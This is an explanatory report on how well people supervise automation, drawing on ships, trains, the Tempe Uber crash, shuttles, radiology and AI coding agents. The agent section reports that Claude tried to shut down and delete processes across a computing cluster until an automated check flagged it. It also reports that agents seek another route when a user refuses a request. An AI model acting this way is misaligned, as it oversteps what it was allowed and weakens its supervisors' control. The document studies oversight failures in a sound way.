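Airports add artificial targets to keep baggage screeners attentive. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message tells her it was a test, and she then inspects the bag without the added picture. If she misses it, a message tells her afterwards. If she reports something when the software has inserted nothing, staff check the bag. The procedure gives her practice and feedback, and gives her employer a record of what she detects.

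Test images also make targets less rare, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tested several remedies for the effect on volunteers searching simulated baggage X-rays, and most failed. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, worked, and the volunteers kept their more lenient response criterion when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Because the remedy changed the criterion and not sensitivity, it should also increase false alarms.

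The formula for the ideal criterion gives an idea of how strong this effect could be on a ship. Suppose real problems are visible at one check in 2,000, the operator makes 48 checks a shift, and her sensitivity is 2.68, as before. Suppose also that she treats any miss, of a test or a real problem, as 100 times as bad as a needless report. The tests raise the odds that a check contains something to report, so her best criterion becomes more lenient:

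| Test events | Hits | False alarms | Needless reports per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| One every five shifts | 85% | 5% | 2.5 |
| One every shift | 95% | 15% | 7 |

One test a week would bring this operator's hit rate to about what it was at the start of her watch in the earlier example. One test a shift would raise it further, but her colleagues would have to deal with seven needless reports. Real operators do not set their criterion this precisely, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. A company would have to count needless reports as well as hits, or it might mistake an operator who reports everything for a vigilant one.

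These gains also depend on the operator being unable to tell tests from real problems. Airport screeners may recognise images they have seen before, or notice that an inserted gun has unnaturally sharp edges. On a ship, a simulated error might always begin on the hour, affect only the radar picture, or grow faster than a real one. An operator who learned these signs would score well by looking for tests. She might also dismiss a real mismatch as another test, or fail to notice one because it didn't look like the usual tests.

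To make this harder, the company would need a large and changing set of faults that occur at varied times. Each fault should have consistent effects across every instrument, so that a false position shifts both the radar comparison and the depth comparison. Some faults should look unlike any earlier test, since players in the baggage-search game were worst at finding the rarest items.

Simulated faults can be dangerous because an operator who mistakes one for a real fault might steer the ship off its safe course. When she reports the fault, the software should tell her it was a test before any command reaches the ship. It should also end the test at once if a real alarm sounds. The company should avoid testing in narrow waters, even though that is where it most wants to know how well its operators are watching.

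### What does a score on test events mean?

An alertness button can show only that an operator is awake, whereas a test event shows whether she noticed a problem. But it takes many tests to measure this with any precision. Suppose an operator detects 32 of 40 test events, so her observed detection rate is 80%. A standard method for finding the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result is the Wilson interval:

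[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.80, and n is the number of tests, 40. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, a fixed number rather than the function z used earlier to calculate d′. The interval is centred on 0.774 and extends 0.121 on either side, from about 65% to 90%. The operator could therefore be missing anywhere from about one problem in three to one in ten.

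A colleague who detected 36 of the 40 would have an interval of about 77% to 96%. The two ranges overlap so much that the company would have little basis for calling her the better watchkeeper, and even less for disciplining the other. Even a watchkeeper who detected all 40 could plausibly have a true rate as low as 91%.

Completing 40 tests takes an operator eight working weeks at one test a shift, or most of a year at one every five shifts. By the earlier calculation, looking for a vigilance decrement would take about 240 tests. Twelve operators, each tested once a shift, could complete those in four working weeks, but the result would describe the group, not individual operators.

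The interval covers only the uncertainty from having few tests, not the possibility that the tests were easier to notice than real problems or that operators warned each other about them. If the simulated radar errors were all a kilometre wide, a score of 80% would be weak evidence of how often she would notice an error of 400 metres.

### Would more ships help?

Giving a bored operator more ships is the cheapest remedy, since the company can employ fewer people. Kelley and colleagues' first session offers some support. Soldiers were more accurate with 19 events a minute than they were with 4 once the first half-hour had passed. But they were making quick judgements about symbols on a single map, whereas an operator has to keep track of each extra ship's voyage plan, traffic and recent history. In the Trondheim experiment, participants with three ferries did worse than those with one.

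More ships would not give her many more problems to find, either. At the failure rate assumed earlier, she would find one about every 21 shifts with 12 ships, instead of every 42 with six.

Giving an operator more ships to monitor would leave most of her boredom in calm weather and could overload her in rough weather. Suppose each ship needs an hour of her help once every 50 hours in calm weather and once every ten hours in rough weather. Six ships would keep her busy for 12% of a calm shift and 60% of a rough one. With 12 ships, she would still have nothing but monitoring to do for about three-quarters of a calm shift, but in rough weather she would face 12 hours of work for every ten hours on watch.

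Giving her 12 ships instead of six would also halve the number of times she checked each one. At ten minutes per ship, a round of 12 takes two hours, so she would check the drifting ship once before it reached the shoal instead of twice. Suppose the extra work kept her alert enough to detect 85% of mismatches at each check, while boredom with six ships lowered her rate to 70%. If the checks were independent, which is optimistic, the bored operator's two checks would still give her a 91% chance of finding the error, compared with 85% for the busier operator's single check.

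A company could try to keep the load steady by giving each operator more ships in calm weather and moving the extra ships to other desks when the forecast worsened. But the operators at those desks would have to take over ships they had not been following, just as the weather made their own ships more demanding.

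## Can alarms and alertness checks replace continuous watching?

A remote operations centre could check regularly that an operator is alert and send for someone else if she isn't. It could also let her stop watching and have the automation call her when it reaches its limits. Neither approach requires her to concentrate for hours, but they can fail in different ways.

### The watch alarm on a ship's bridge

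A bridge navigational watch alarm goes off unless the officer on watch shows regularly that he is there. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) set out the sequence. The master chooses an interval of between 3 and 12 minutes. If the interval is 12 minutes and the officer does nothing, the alarm escalates as follows:

| Time since the last reset | What happens |
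|---|---|
| 12 min | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 12 min 15 s | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 12 min 30 s | An alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is |
| 14 min | An alarm sounds where other crew members who could help are |

The officer can cancel the sequence and restart the interval with a single action, such as pressing a button. The buttons must be in places that allow a proper lookout, and holding one down does not extend the interval. On larger ships, the last step may come up to three minutes after the master's alarm, to give the master time to reach the bridge.

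The IMO wanted a cheap way to detect that illness, an accident or an attack had incapacitated the officer. The alarm suits that purpose, but it is slow. If an officer collapsed just after pressing the button, a ship making 12 knots would travel 2.5 nautical miles before the master heard anything.

The IMO also writes that the system "monitors the awareness" of the officer, but a button cannot do that. In the drifting-ship example, the operator could press the button on time about ten times during the last two hours before the shoal without noticing that the radar and the chart disagreed.

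The alarm would still be worth having ashore, alerting a supervisor instead of the master, because an operator alone at night might faint or fall asleep. The interval is hard to choose. At a 12-minute setting, she could doze until the buzzer woke her, press the button and doze again. IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft revision of the technical standard for these alarms, also lists settings of 3 and 6 minutes. At 3 minutes, she would press the button up to 160 times in an eight-hour shift and could easily start doing it out of habit.

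### Train drivers and the safety pedal

*The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) studied the device used on German trains to check on drivers. On older trains, the driver only had to keep a handle pressed down, which a heavy object or a dead body could also do. With the SIFA, the driver holds down a pedal or button but must release it briefly at least every 35 seconds. A lamp lights after 30 seconds without a release, a horn sounds at 32.5, and the emergency brake stops the train at 35. Letting go for more than five seconds also triggers the brake.

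The researchers interviewed about 50 drivers, who said that after several months the pedal became "second nature". Some described drivers who had closed their eyes, snored or let their heads drop but still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. On real journeys, most drivers released the pedal in a steady rhythm every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp came on. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, had already reported that this rhythm let drivers work the device correctly even when their vigilance was low.

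Peter and colleagues recorded people's brain activity while they worked a SIFA pedal in a dark, silent room. The participants had phases of light sleep, but they did not press the pedal while asleep. They had learned to wake up just enough to work it, with their brain activity rising briefly just before each release and then falling again as they sank back towards sleep.

These were sample recordings, and the pedal was the only task, so they can't show how often working drivers reach this state or what they would miss. The team's road experiments, in which people drove a car at night on monotonous routes with a simulated SIFA, are better evidence. Their driving deteriorated markedly and their brain activity showed reduced vigilance, but even those with no SIFA training kept operating the device satisfactorily.

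Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of this in a train simulator study, *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*. Professional drivers missed hardly any prompts from a similar device, and they missed no more after an hour of tiring mental work than before it, although they felt much sleepier.

Some systems also count ordinary work as a sign of alertness. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the timer on a locomotive resets when the driver moves the throttle or a brake handle, or uses the horn or bell. Berdal, Gadmer and Richard, in *Towards cooperative management of fatigue and vigilance in railway operations*, describe a similar system for trams. It spares drivers some of the strain of constantly working a pedal, but they object that it still equates activity with vigilance. It also has to revert to the ordinary device when the driver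 is coasting and has no controls to move.

A remote operator on a quiet shift is in that position for hours. If mouse movements reset her alarm, she could keep it from sounding by scrolling through dashboards without taking them in. A check that required information about the ship, like the reports discussed earlier, would be harder to pass without looking, but it would test only whether she knew that information.

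### Monitoring the eyes, heart and brain

Measuring an operator's physical signs of sleepiness doesn't require her to press anything, so habit can't defeat it the way it can defeat a button check. Some cars already use the driver's face or head tilt to warn of sleepiness. A shore centre could use a similar warning to signal that an operator should take a break.

Bosch and colleagues tested a wide range of sensors on professional train drivers, 14 in a simulator and six on a real railway line closed to other traffic. Each drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a demanding memory task, then drove for another 15 minutes. On a nine-point scale, average sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the real line.

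As the researchers expected, drivers in both settings breathed more slowly on the second drive and the time between their heartbeats varied more, which suggests lower arousal. Brain activity, blink duration and the skin's electrical conductance showed no clear pattern of fatigue. Drivers reacted faster on the second drive, probably because they had practised.

None of the differences was statistically significant. The study also had no comparison group that skipped the memory task, so breathing might have slowed because participants sat for two hours or grew used to the experiment. The researchers also point out that an hour of hard mental work produces active fatigue, while drivers who supervise automation are more likely to develop passive fatigue. Heart and breathing measures look like the best candidates for further tests, but these results are not enough to set an alarm threshold.

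The equipment in the experiment also failed often outside the laboratory. Vibration disconnected cables, and running several wireless sensors together overloaded the connection. On the real line, the researchers obtained blink data from only three of the six drivers. A shore centre doesn't vibrate and has steadier lighting, so it should lose less data, but operators would have to tolerate the sensors every day. The train drivers found the breathing belt comfortable and the eye-tracking glasses the least comfortable of the sensors.

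Bosch and colleagues did not report how accurately their sensors could identify a tired driver, or how many false alarms they would cause. They note that simulator studies have often reported high accuracy for brain recordings, but with small samples and short sessions, and that such measures can be much less valid in other settings. Blink measures detected impairment in severely sleep-deprived drivers on a test track, but that is easier than detecting that a rested operator's mind has wandered. In the simulated-autopilot experiment by Ficarella and colleagues, eye recordings predicted slow responses only slightly better than guessing.

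Even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose software checks an operator every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour shift, and she is dangerously drowsy at 5% of those checks. If the software detects 90% of the drowsy moments and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will give about four correct warnings and nine false ones. If every warning led to a ten-minute break, she would spend more than a quarter of her shift away from the screens, mostly because of false alarms. If the warnings only sounded a buzzer, she might learn to ignore them. Berdal and colleagues add that constant prompting may improve performance briefly but worsen fatigue in the long run, because it prevents rest.

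The measurements also reveal more than a company needs to know. Berdal and colleagues note that heart and skin readings can show stress but can't easily distinguish stress at work from that at home. Bosch and colleagues raise privacy concerns about continuous filming. A company could show warnings only to the operator and delete the recordings, but then it would struggle to check how often the system was wrong.

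Automation complacency would escape most of these sensors anyway, because a complacent operator may have nothing unusual about her heart or breathing.

### An operator on call

If nobody can be sure an operator is watching, the company could design the job so that she doesn't have to watch. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes a workplace for someone who has been idle for a long time when an alarm calls her to her desk.

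The operator first sees a display called "quickly getting into the loop". In the example, another ship is approaching and may collide with hers. An orange border marks this as a warning that requires no action from her. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and further symbols show the weather, visibility and sea state. The display also shows the software's interpretation of the situation and its planned manoeuvre, with a countdown to the start. She can let the manoeuvre proceed, click on an alternative or, as a last resort, take manual control.

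If the operator doesn't answer in time, the ship carries out its own plan or goes into its fail-safe mode. Porathe insists that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. The ship must therefore be able to stay safe without her for at least as long as she needs to understand the situation.

How long an operator takes to respond depends on what she was doing, so Porathe proposes "operator readiness levels", each with a maximum response time that the software can plan around. A shift could combine port approaches, when she has one ship and must respond at once, with ocean passages, when she has several ships and more time. This would break up the monotony.

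Letting the operator wait in a lounge with a pager may be legally awkward. Porathe describes the centre as being in "constant control" of the ship, with the operator as its captain. Regulators would have to decide whether an operator who is only on call meets that description.

### How long does it take to regain the picture?

The closest experience at sea is when the officer on watch calls for help from a master who is asleep or at dinner. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* reports a survey of 47 master mariners about such calls. They estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimate was ten minutes. More experienced masters did not give shorter estimates.

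Masters recalling their most stressful call estimated that they had needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available. A master who needed ten minutes would have been too late, even though the margin seems comfortable. The estimates also rely on memory and come only from people who were still working afterwards.

A remote operator might be faster than the masters because she only has to cross a room. But the masters had an officer to brief them, while an operator ashore would have only the equipment. In their most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 said the same of the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment.

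A centre also has to plan for an operator not responding to an alarm. If it copied the timing of the bridge alarm, it would call a backup operator after 30 seconds. If she then took three minutes to understand the situation, about four and a half of the 8.1 minutes would remain for the manoeuvre. If she took eight minutes, the time would run out before she could help the ship.

On ships with unattended engine rooms, the duty engineer can already rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds. The Korean technology company Avikus wants to extend this arrangement to the bridge. In June 2026 it began a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge" with its parent company HD Hyundai, Polaris Shipping and the classification society ABS, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The study uses a very large ore carrier that spends much of its time on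 the open ocean. Polaris will use the ship's operating data to decide when the bridge can be empty, allowing for how long the crew take to respond.

This is a study, not an approval, and the people on call would be on board. Plans for calling on someone ashore are also at an early stage. In *Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries*, Park, Johnsen and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop on moving supervision of MF Estelle, an autonomous ferry in Stockholm, to a centre where fewer people would manage several vessels. Participants wanted alarms and cameras to keep operators informed, and worried about collisions in heavy traffic and about fires on the ferry and in the centre.

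### Problems the automation does not know it has

An on-call operator depends on the automation to recognise that something is wrong. Porathe concedes that his display works only if the software has interpreted the situation correctly, which it won't always do. A wrong interpretation could be worse than none, because the display's clear picture and countdown would encourage the operator to accept it.

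Software can also detect a fault correctly but respond to it in the wrong way. Porathe discusses the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. That morning, its generators had set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. In the afternoon, when the ship was close to a rocky shore, the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage. The ship came within about ten minutes and a ship's length of grounding before the crew restored power.

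Porathe uses an interim investigation report to argue that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown and risk damaging the engines. The sensors had detected the low oil, but the protective system did not take the rocks into account. An operator ashore could have deferred the shutdown if the designers had provided that option, but could not have gone down to the engine room to restart the generators.

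The drifting ship is a harder case because its software detects nothing wrong, so an on-call operator would still be in the lounge when the ship reached the shoal. Designers could turn this takeover into a handover by adding an alarm that compares the satellite position with the radar and the measured depth. They can do this for every failure they foresee, though each new alarm is also a source of false alarms. Keeping a person at the screens is meant to cover unforeseen failures.

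### Is the watching operator a real backup?

Suppose the alarms miss 2% of problems and a watching operator misses 30%. It is tempting to multiply the two figures:

0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

Together they would then miss only 0.6% of problems. But this is correct only if their misses are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to miss a problem when the alarms have missed it too. If she misses 80% of the problems that the alarms miss, the result is:

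0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

Of 10,000 problems, the alarms would miss 200. The operator would also miss 60 of these in the first case and 160 in the second.

There are good reasons to expect the second case. A faint or slowly growing error is hard for both software and people to detect. The alarms and the operator's screens may use the same faulty sensor. Reliable alarms can also make the operator complacent.

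An ordinary test of the operator would not reveal this. If she misses 30% of all faults and 80% of those that set off no alarm, she must be missing about 29% of the rest. A test of 200 typical faults would include only about four that set off no alarm, too few to show the difference. A company would have to test her specifically on faults of that kind.

The result could change how the company spends its money. Continuous watching catches 70% of the problems the alarms miss if the operator's misses are independent of the alarms', but only 20% at the 80% miss rate. In that second case, alarms that missed 1.5% of problems instead of 2% would let slightly fewer problems through with nobody watching than the old alarms do with an operator watching all night.

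That comparison counts a problem as solved once someone knows about it, which favours the on-call design. If an operator called from other work failed to deal with 1% of the alarmed problems in time, the share of problems solved would fall by almost another percentage point. A watching operator would fail at some of these too, but perhaps fewer, because she might already know what the ship was doing.

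The company could also have an on-call operator come to the desk every two hours, carefully compare each ship's radar, depth and position, and return to other work. In the drifting-ship case, the ship reaches the shoal four hours after the error begins, so she would usually check the ship twice before then, although the error might be too small to see the first time. If the error grew four times as fast, the ship would reach the shoal in an hour, and the whole error could occur between her visits.

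## What carries over to people supervising other automated systems?

A test driver in an automated car and a programmer whose software edits files by itself both supervise automation that usually works. The findings about ships apply to them to the extent that their work shares five features of a remote operator's quiet watch: failures are rare, no alarm reliably catches them, the watch lasts for hours, the operator has little to do, and there is limited time to respond once a failure begins.

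These features cause different problems. Rare failures encourage reluctance to report and complacency, while long hours with little to do bring on the vigilance decrement and passive fatigue. Someone who is busy all day can therefore be complacent without being underloaded. The time available determines whether noticing a problem late still helps. Few jobs share all five features with the ship:

| Job | Are failures rare? | Does an alarm catch them? | Length of watch | Amount to do | Time to respond |
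|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote ship operator | Yes | Not all | Hours | Little | Often hours |
| Test driver in an automated car | Less so, as the system is unfinished | Not all | Hours | Little | Seconds |
| Operator on an automated shuttle | Serious ones are | Not all | Hours, with breaks | Some | Seconds |
| Radiologist using AI | Usually | No | Hours | A judgement on every image | Minutes or more |
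| Programmer supervising a coding agent | Dangerous actions are | Some | Minutes to hours | Many approvals and reviews | Unlimited if the action can wait |

### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car could no longer brake hard enough to prevent it. Uber had designed the car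 not to brake in an emergency just to reduce the severity of a crash, so it relied on the operator to intervene.

The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time.

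The NTSB blamed this on automation complacency. A vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because the operator put the phone in place at the start of the trip and streamed the show throughout, rather than starting out watchful and then fading. She had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, and Uber required a break only after four and a half hours. She had also had a seven-hour opportunity to sleep, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Earlier on the same trip, on the road where the crash later happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, long enough for a car at 45 miles an hour to cover a third of a mile. Occasional glances were enough for one participant in the MIT drone simulation, but a pedestrian may be visible for only a few seconds.

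Uber had also removed other protections. Five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, so they had little idea how many operators were looking at their phones. It also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own software was driving, because its radar and the car's might interfere with each other. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. With no reaction from the driver, the factory braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that a second automatic system could have helped even while the operator was looking at her phone.

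The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, the critic Green argues that this blames a person for a loss of vigilance that so many routine runs made inevitable. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since the operator had a show playing from the start of the trip. But the NTSB itself concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber relied on one person to do that as its last defence.

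After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. The cameras could discourage operators from watching television, but the alert might come too late in a crash like the one in Tempe, where there were only about several seconds to react.

### Shuttle operators at both ends of a shift

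A single crash can't show how attentive operators usually are. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight operators of the shuttles on a 3.7-kilometre route in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles travelled at about 13 kilometres an hour, and the operators on board looked after passengers and took over when necessary. In the first and last hours of an afternoon shift, they wore eye-tracking glasses and rated their sleepiness every five minutes.

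Sleepiness rose by about one point on a nine-point scale during each hour, but it was not significantly higher in the last hour than in the first, and most operators stayed alert. The researchers also picked out places on the route where safe driving required a look in a particular direction, such as behind the shuttle when leaving a stop. Averaged over those places, operators failed to look this often:

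| Direction | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 58% | 57% |
| Right | 40% | 36% |
| Left | 21% | 22% |

Operators were skipping more than half of the looks behind them from the start of the shift. Someone who compared only the start and end of the shift would find no clear decline and might miss this problem. The comparison also can't rule out a decline within each hour, because the published glance figures combine each hour's laps, and operators had a break between the two sessions.

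Ahlström and colleagues suggest that the operators may have relied too much on the shuttle, but they add that some may have used peripheral vision, which the glasses do not record. The shuttles had already been running for more than a year, and without recordings from the first weeks, it is hard to say whether the operators had stopped looking as they came to trust the vehicles or had never looked very often.

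Lack of rest does not seem to have been the main problem. In a separate two-month study at the same site, operators slept for less than six hours before 27% of shifts but rated themselves as sleepy at the start or end of only about 1%. Their employer had picked them for their health and dedication and scheduled their work carefully. Ahlström and colleagues call this a best case, yet the operators still often failed to look where they should.

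### Reading images with AI

Software that looks for disease in medical images creates a similar risk. Sharpe and colleagues argue that the person reading the images goes from actively looking for disease to passively overseeing the software, and that the better the software becomes, the less prepared that person will be when it makes a mistake. They add that when several people work with the same software, each may assume that a colleague or the software will catch an error. These predictions come from general research on attention, not from measurements of radiologists using AI.

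A radiologist's job also differs from a quiet watch because she judges every image, and each image stays in view until she has finished with it. In the earlier research on mammograms, readers mostly improved over a session, so any harm from the software would not necessarily take the form of a decline over time. A more direct danger is that, even on the first image of the day, she could defer to the software when it finds nothing and trust its result over what she can see herself.

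Telling deference from a decline requires readers to judge the same images with and without the software's answer, both early and late in a session. Suppose researchers chose images of tumours that the software had missed and got these invented results:

| Tumours that readers found | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 80% | 75% |
| With the software's answer of "nothing found" | 60% | 55% |

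In this case, deference would account for a loss of 20 percentage points and time on task for only five. A break would address the loss from time on task, while hiding the software's answer until the reader had recorded her own would address the loss from deference, though she might still change her mind on seeing it. If the figure in the bottom right corner were 40%, the software would also be making the decline steeper.

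The same test would be useful on a ship, because a green flag on a dashboard is also a displayed answer. The operator may look at a misplaced radar echo and decide it can't matter because the system shows everything within limits.

### Approving what a software agent does

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A coding agent, for example, writes programs, edits files and runs commands. Many agents pause for the user's approval before certain actions, so supervising one can involve repeated small handovers.

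Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they refuse requests they clearly should refuse.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary approval request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

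This looks like a decline in detection, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. Even if the early detection rate had lasted all session, 83% of testers would have approved the command, so shorter sessions would have prevented few of the approvals.

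An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing most permission requests with the check. It also doesn't say how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

The published counts also imply that adding the testers as a backup to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the check blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). As with the ship's alarms and its operator in the earlier calculation, the misses were not independent, and people did worst on the cases where a backup was needed.

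*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their habits when using coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Careful code review is a poor safeguard against a command that deletes data, because the deletion may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This held after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing that failures happen may not be enough to make people check for them.

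The developers were not underloaded. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. They most often gave that rating to understanding code they had not written. They were more like the ferry engineers who dealt with constant false alarms than like an operator on a quiet watch. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. The study suggests they may have done this out of habit, fatigue or hurry, rather than because they had come to trust the agent.

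Some users of AI agents turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and noted that users who leave the requests on may have to answer hundreds in a session. Like accident reports from ships, these reports exclude sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk.

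### When users interrupt

People who stop approving each step may still be watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something went wrong. The figures don't show how often something went wrong and nobody stepped in.

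Users seem to interrupt agents mainly over problems they can see. The most common reasons in the survey by Wu and colleagues were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people supervising web agents step in when the agent gets stuck in a loop or ignores a requirement such as a price limit. Some also stop it in advance when they fear a mistake they could not undo.

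Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people notice problems that are hard to see. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed its checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. Many had checked the code, but only in general ways that could not have revealed the fault. The experiment compared kinds of failure and did not test whether people miss more the longer they work.

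### Work that can wait

An AI agent can often stop for as long as its supervisor needs, whereas a ship on a collision course keeps moving while its operator works out what is happening. The supervisor can replay the agent's steps, undo its changes or have a second system check them, and she can wait until she is rested to do so. Many designers already avoid long unsupervised runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

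This advantage disappears once an agent does something irreversible, such as publishing a password. Anthropic describes a case in its own offices in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete others, which would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A company can hold such actions until someone has looked at them, because a delay usually does little harm. Refusing permission may not stop the agent, though. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way when a user turns down a request, so a refusal gives a supervisor less control than taking the helm of a ship does.

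When there is too much work for a person to review all of it, she can review a sample. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and she recognises 85% of the harmful actions that she examines. If she examines a random 5% of all actions, she will catch only about 4% of the harmful ones. If software ranks the actions by risk, and the riskiest 5% include 80% of the harmful ones, she will catch 68%. But the ranking helps only with dangers that the software can recognise, and it would probably put something like the drifting ship near the bottom. A random sample can reveal what the ranking leaves out, though slowly. To have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful action, she would need to examine n of them, where

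1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.85)ⁿ = 0.95

which gives about 3,500.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a design for submarines in which a technician who already has combat duties would also oversee AI that sorts security alerts from a network of nearly 1,000 devices. The system would estimate how busy he was from information such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and would handle more of the minor alerts itself when he was busy. It would record every alert it hid from him and regularly make him review a sample of cases.

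Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design, and they call its central claim, that conditions on board predict how well people review, a hypothesis. They hope forced reviews would prevent complacency, partly by making the automation seem less uniformly reliable. That is doubtful if nearly every case in the sample is correct, since each correct case gives the technician another reason to trust the system. The sample would probably need some errors, real or planted.

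### Is human oversight mostly nominal?

On a pessimistic view, a person who supervises reliable automation is mostly there for show. Sharpe and colleagues come close to this view when they describe passive monitoring for rare failures as perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention. The Tempe crash also supports it, as does the 5% of missed commands that Anthropic's testers caught. If this view is right, a company that cites its human supervisor as a safeguard is overstating its system's safety, and the supervisor may take the blame for failures she had little chance of preventing.

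One counterargument is that these results come from badly designed oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes giving supervisors active checks and measuring whether they work. A company could plant known errors in an agent's output, as airports plant test images to check baggage screeners, and monitor whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. It could also divide long tasks among several people and have them regularly work without AI to maintain their skills.

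Some evidence suggests that people examine an agent's work more closely when they have something definite to judge. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, but 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. Neither result shows that active checks catch more dangerous errors. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and developers who inspect changes may be more careful in general.

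The case for active checks is strongest for software agents, because the work can usually wait and planted errors can be harmless. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were only text on a screen, whereas a ship operator who mistakes a simulated fault for a real one might change course. Scheduled checks would not have helped in Tempe, because the pedestrian was in view for only a few seconds. Ships fall between these cases, since a position error that grows for hours leaves time for a planned check of the radar against the chart, but a small boat crossing the bow may not.
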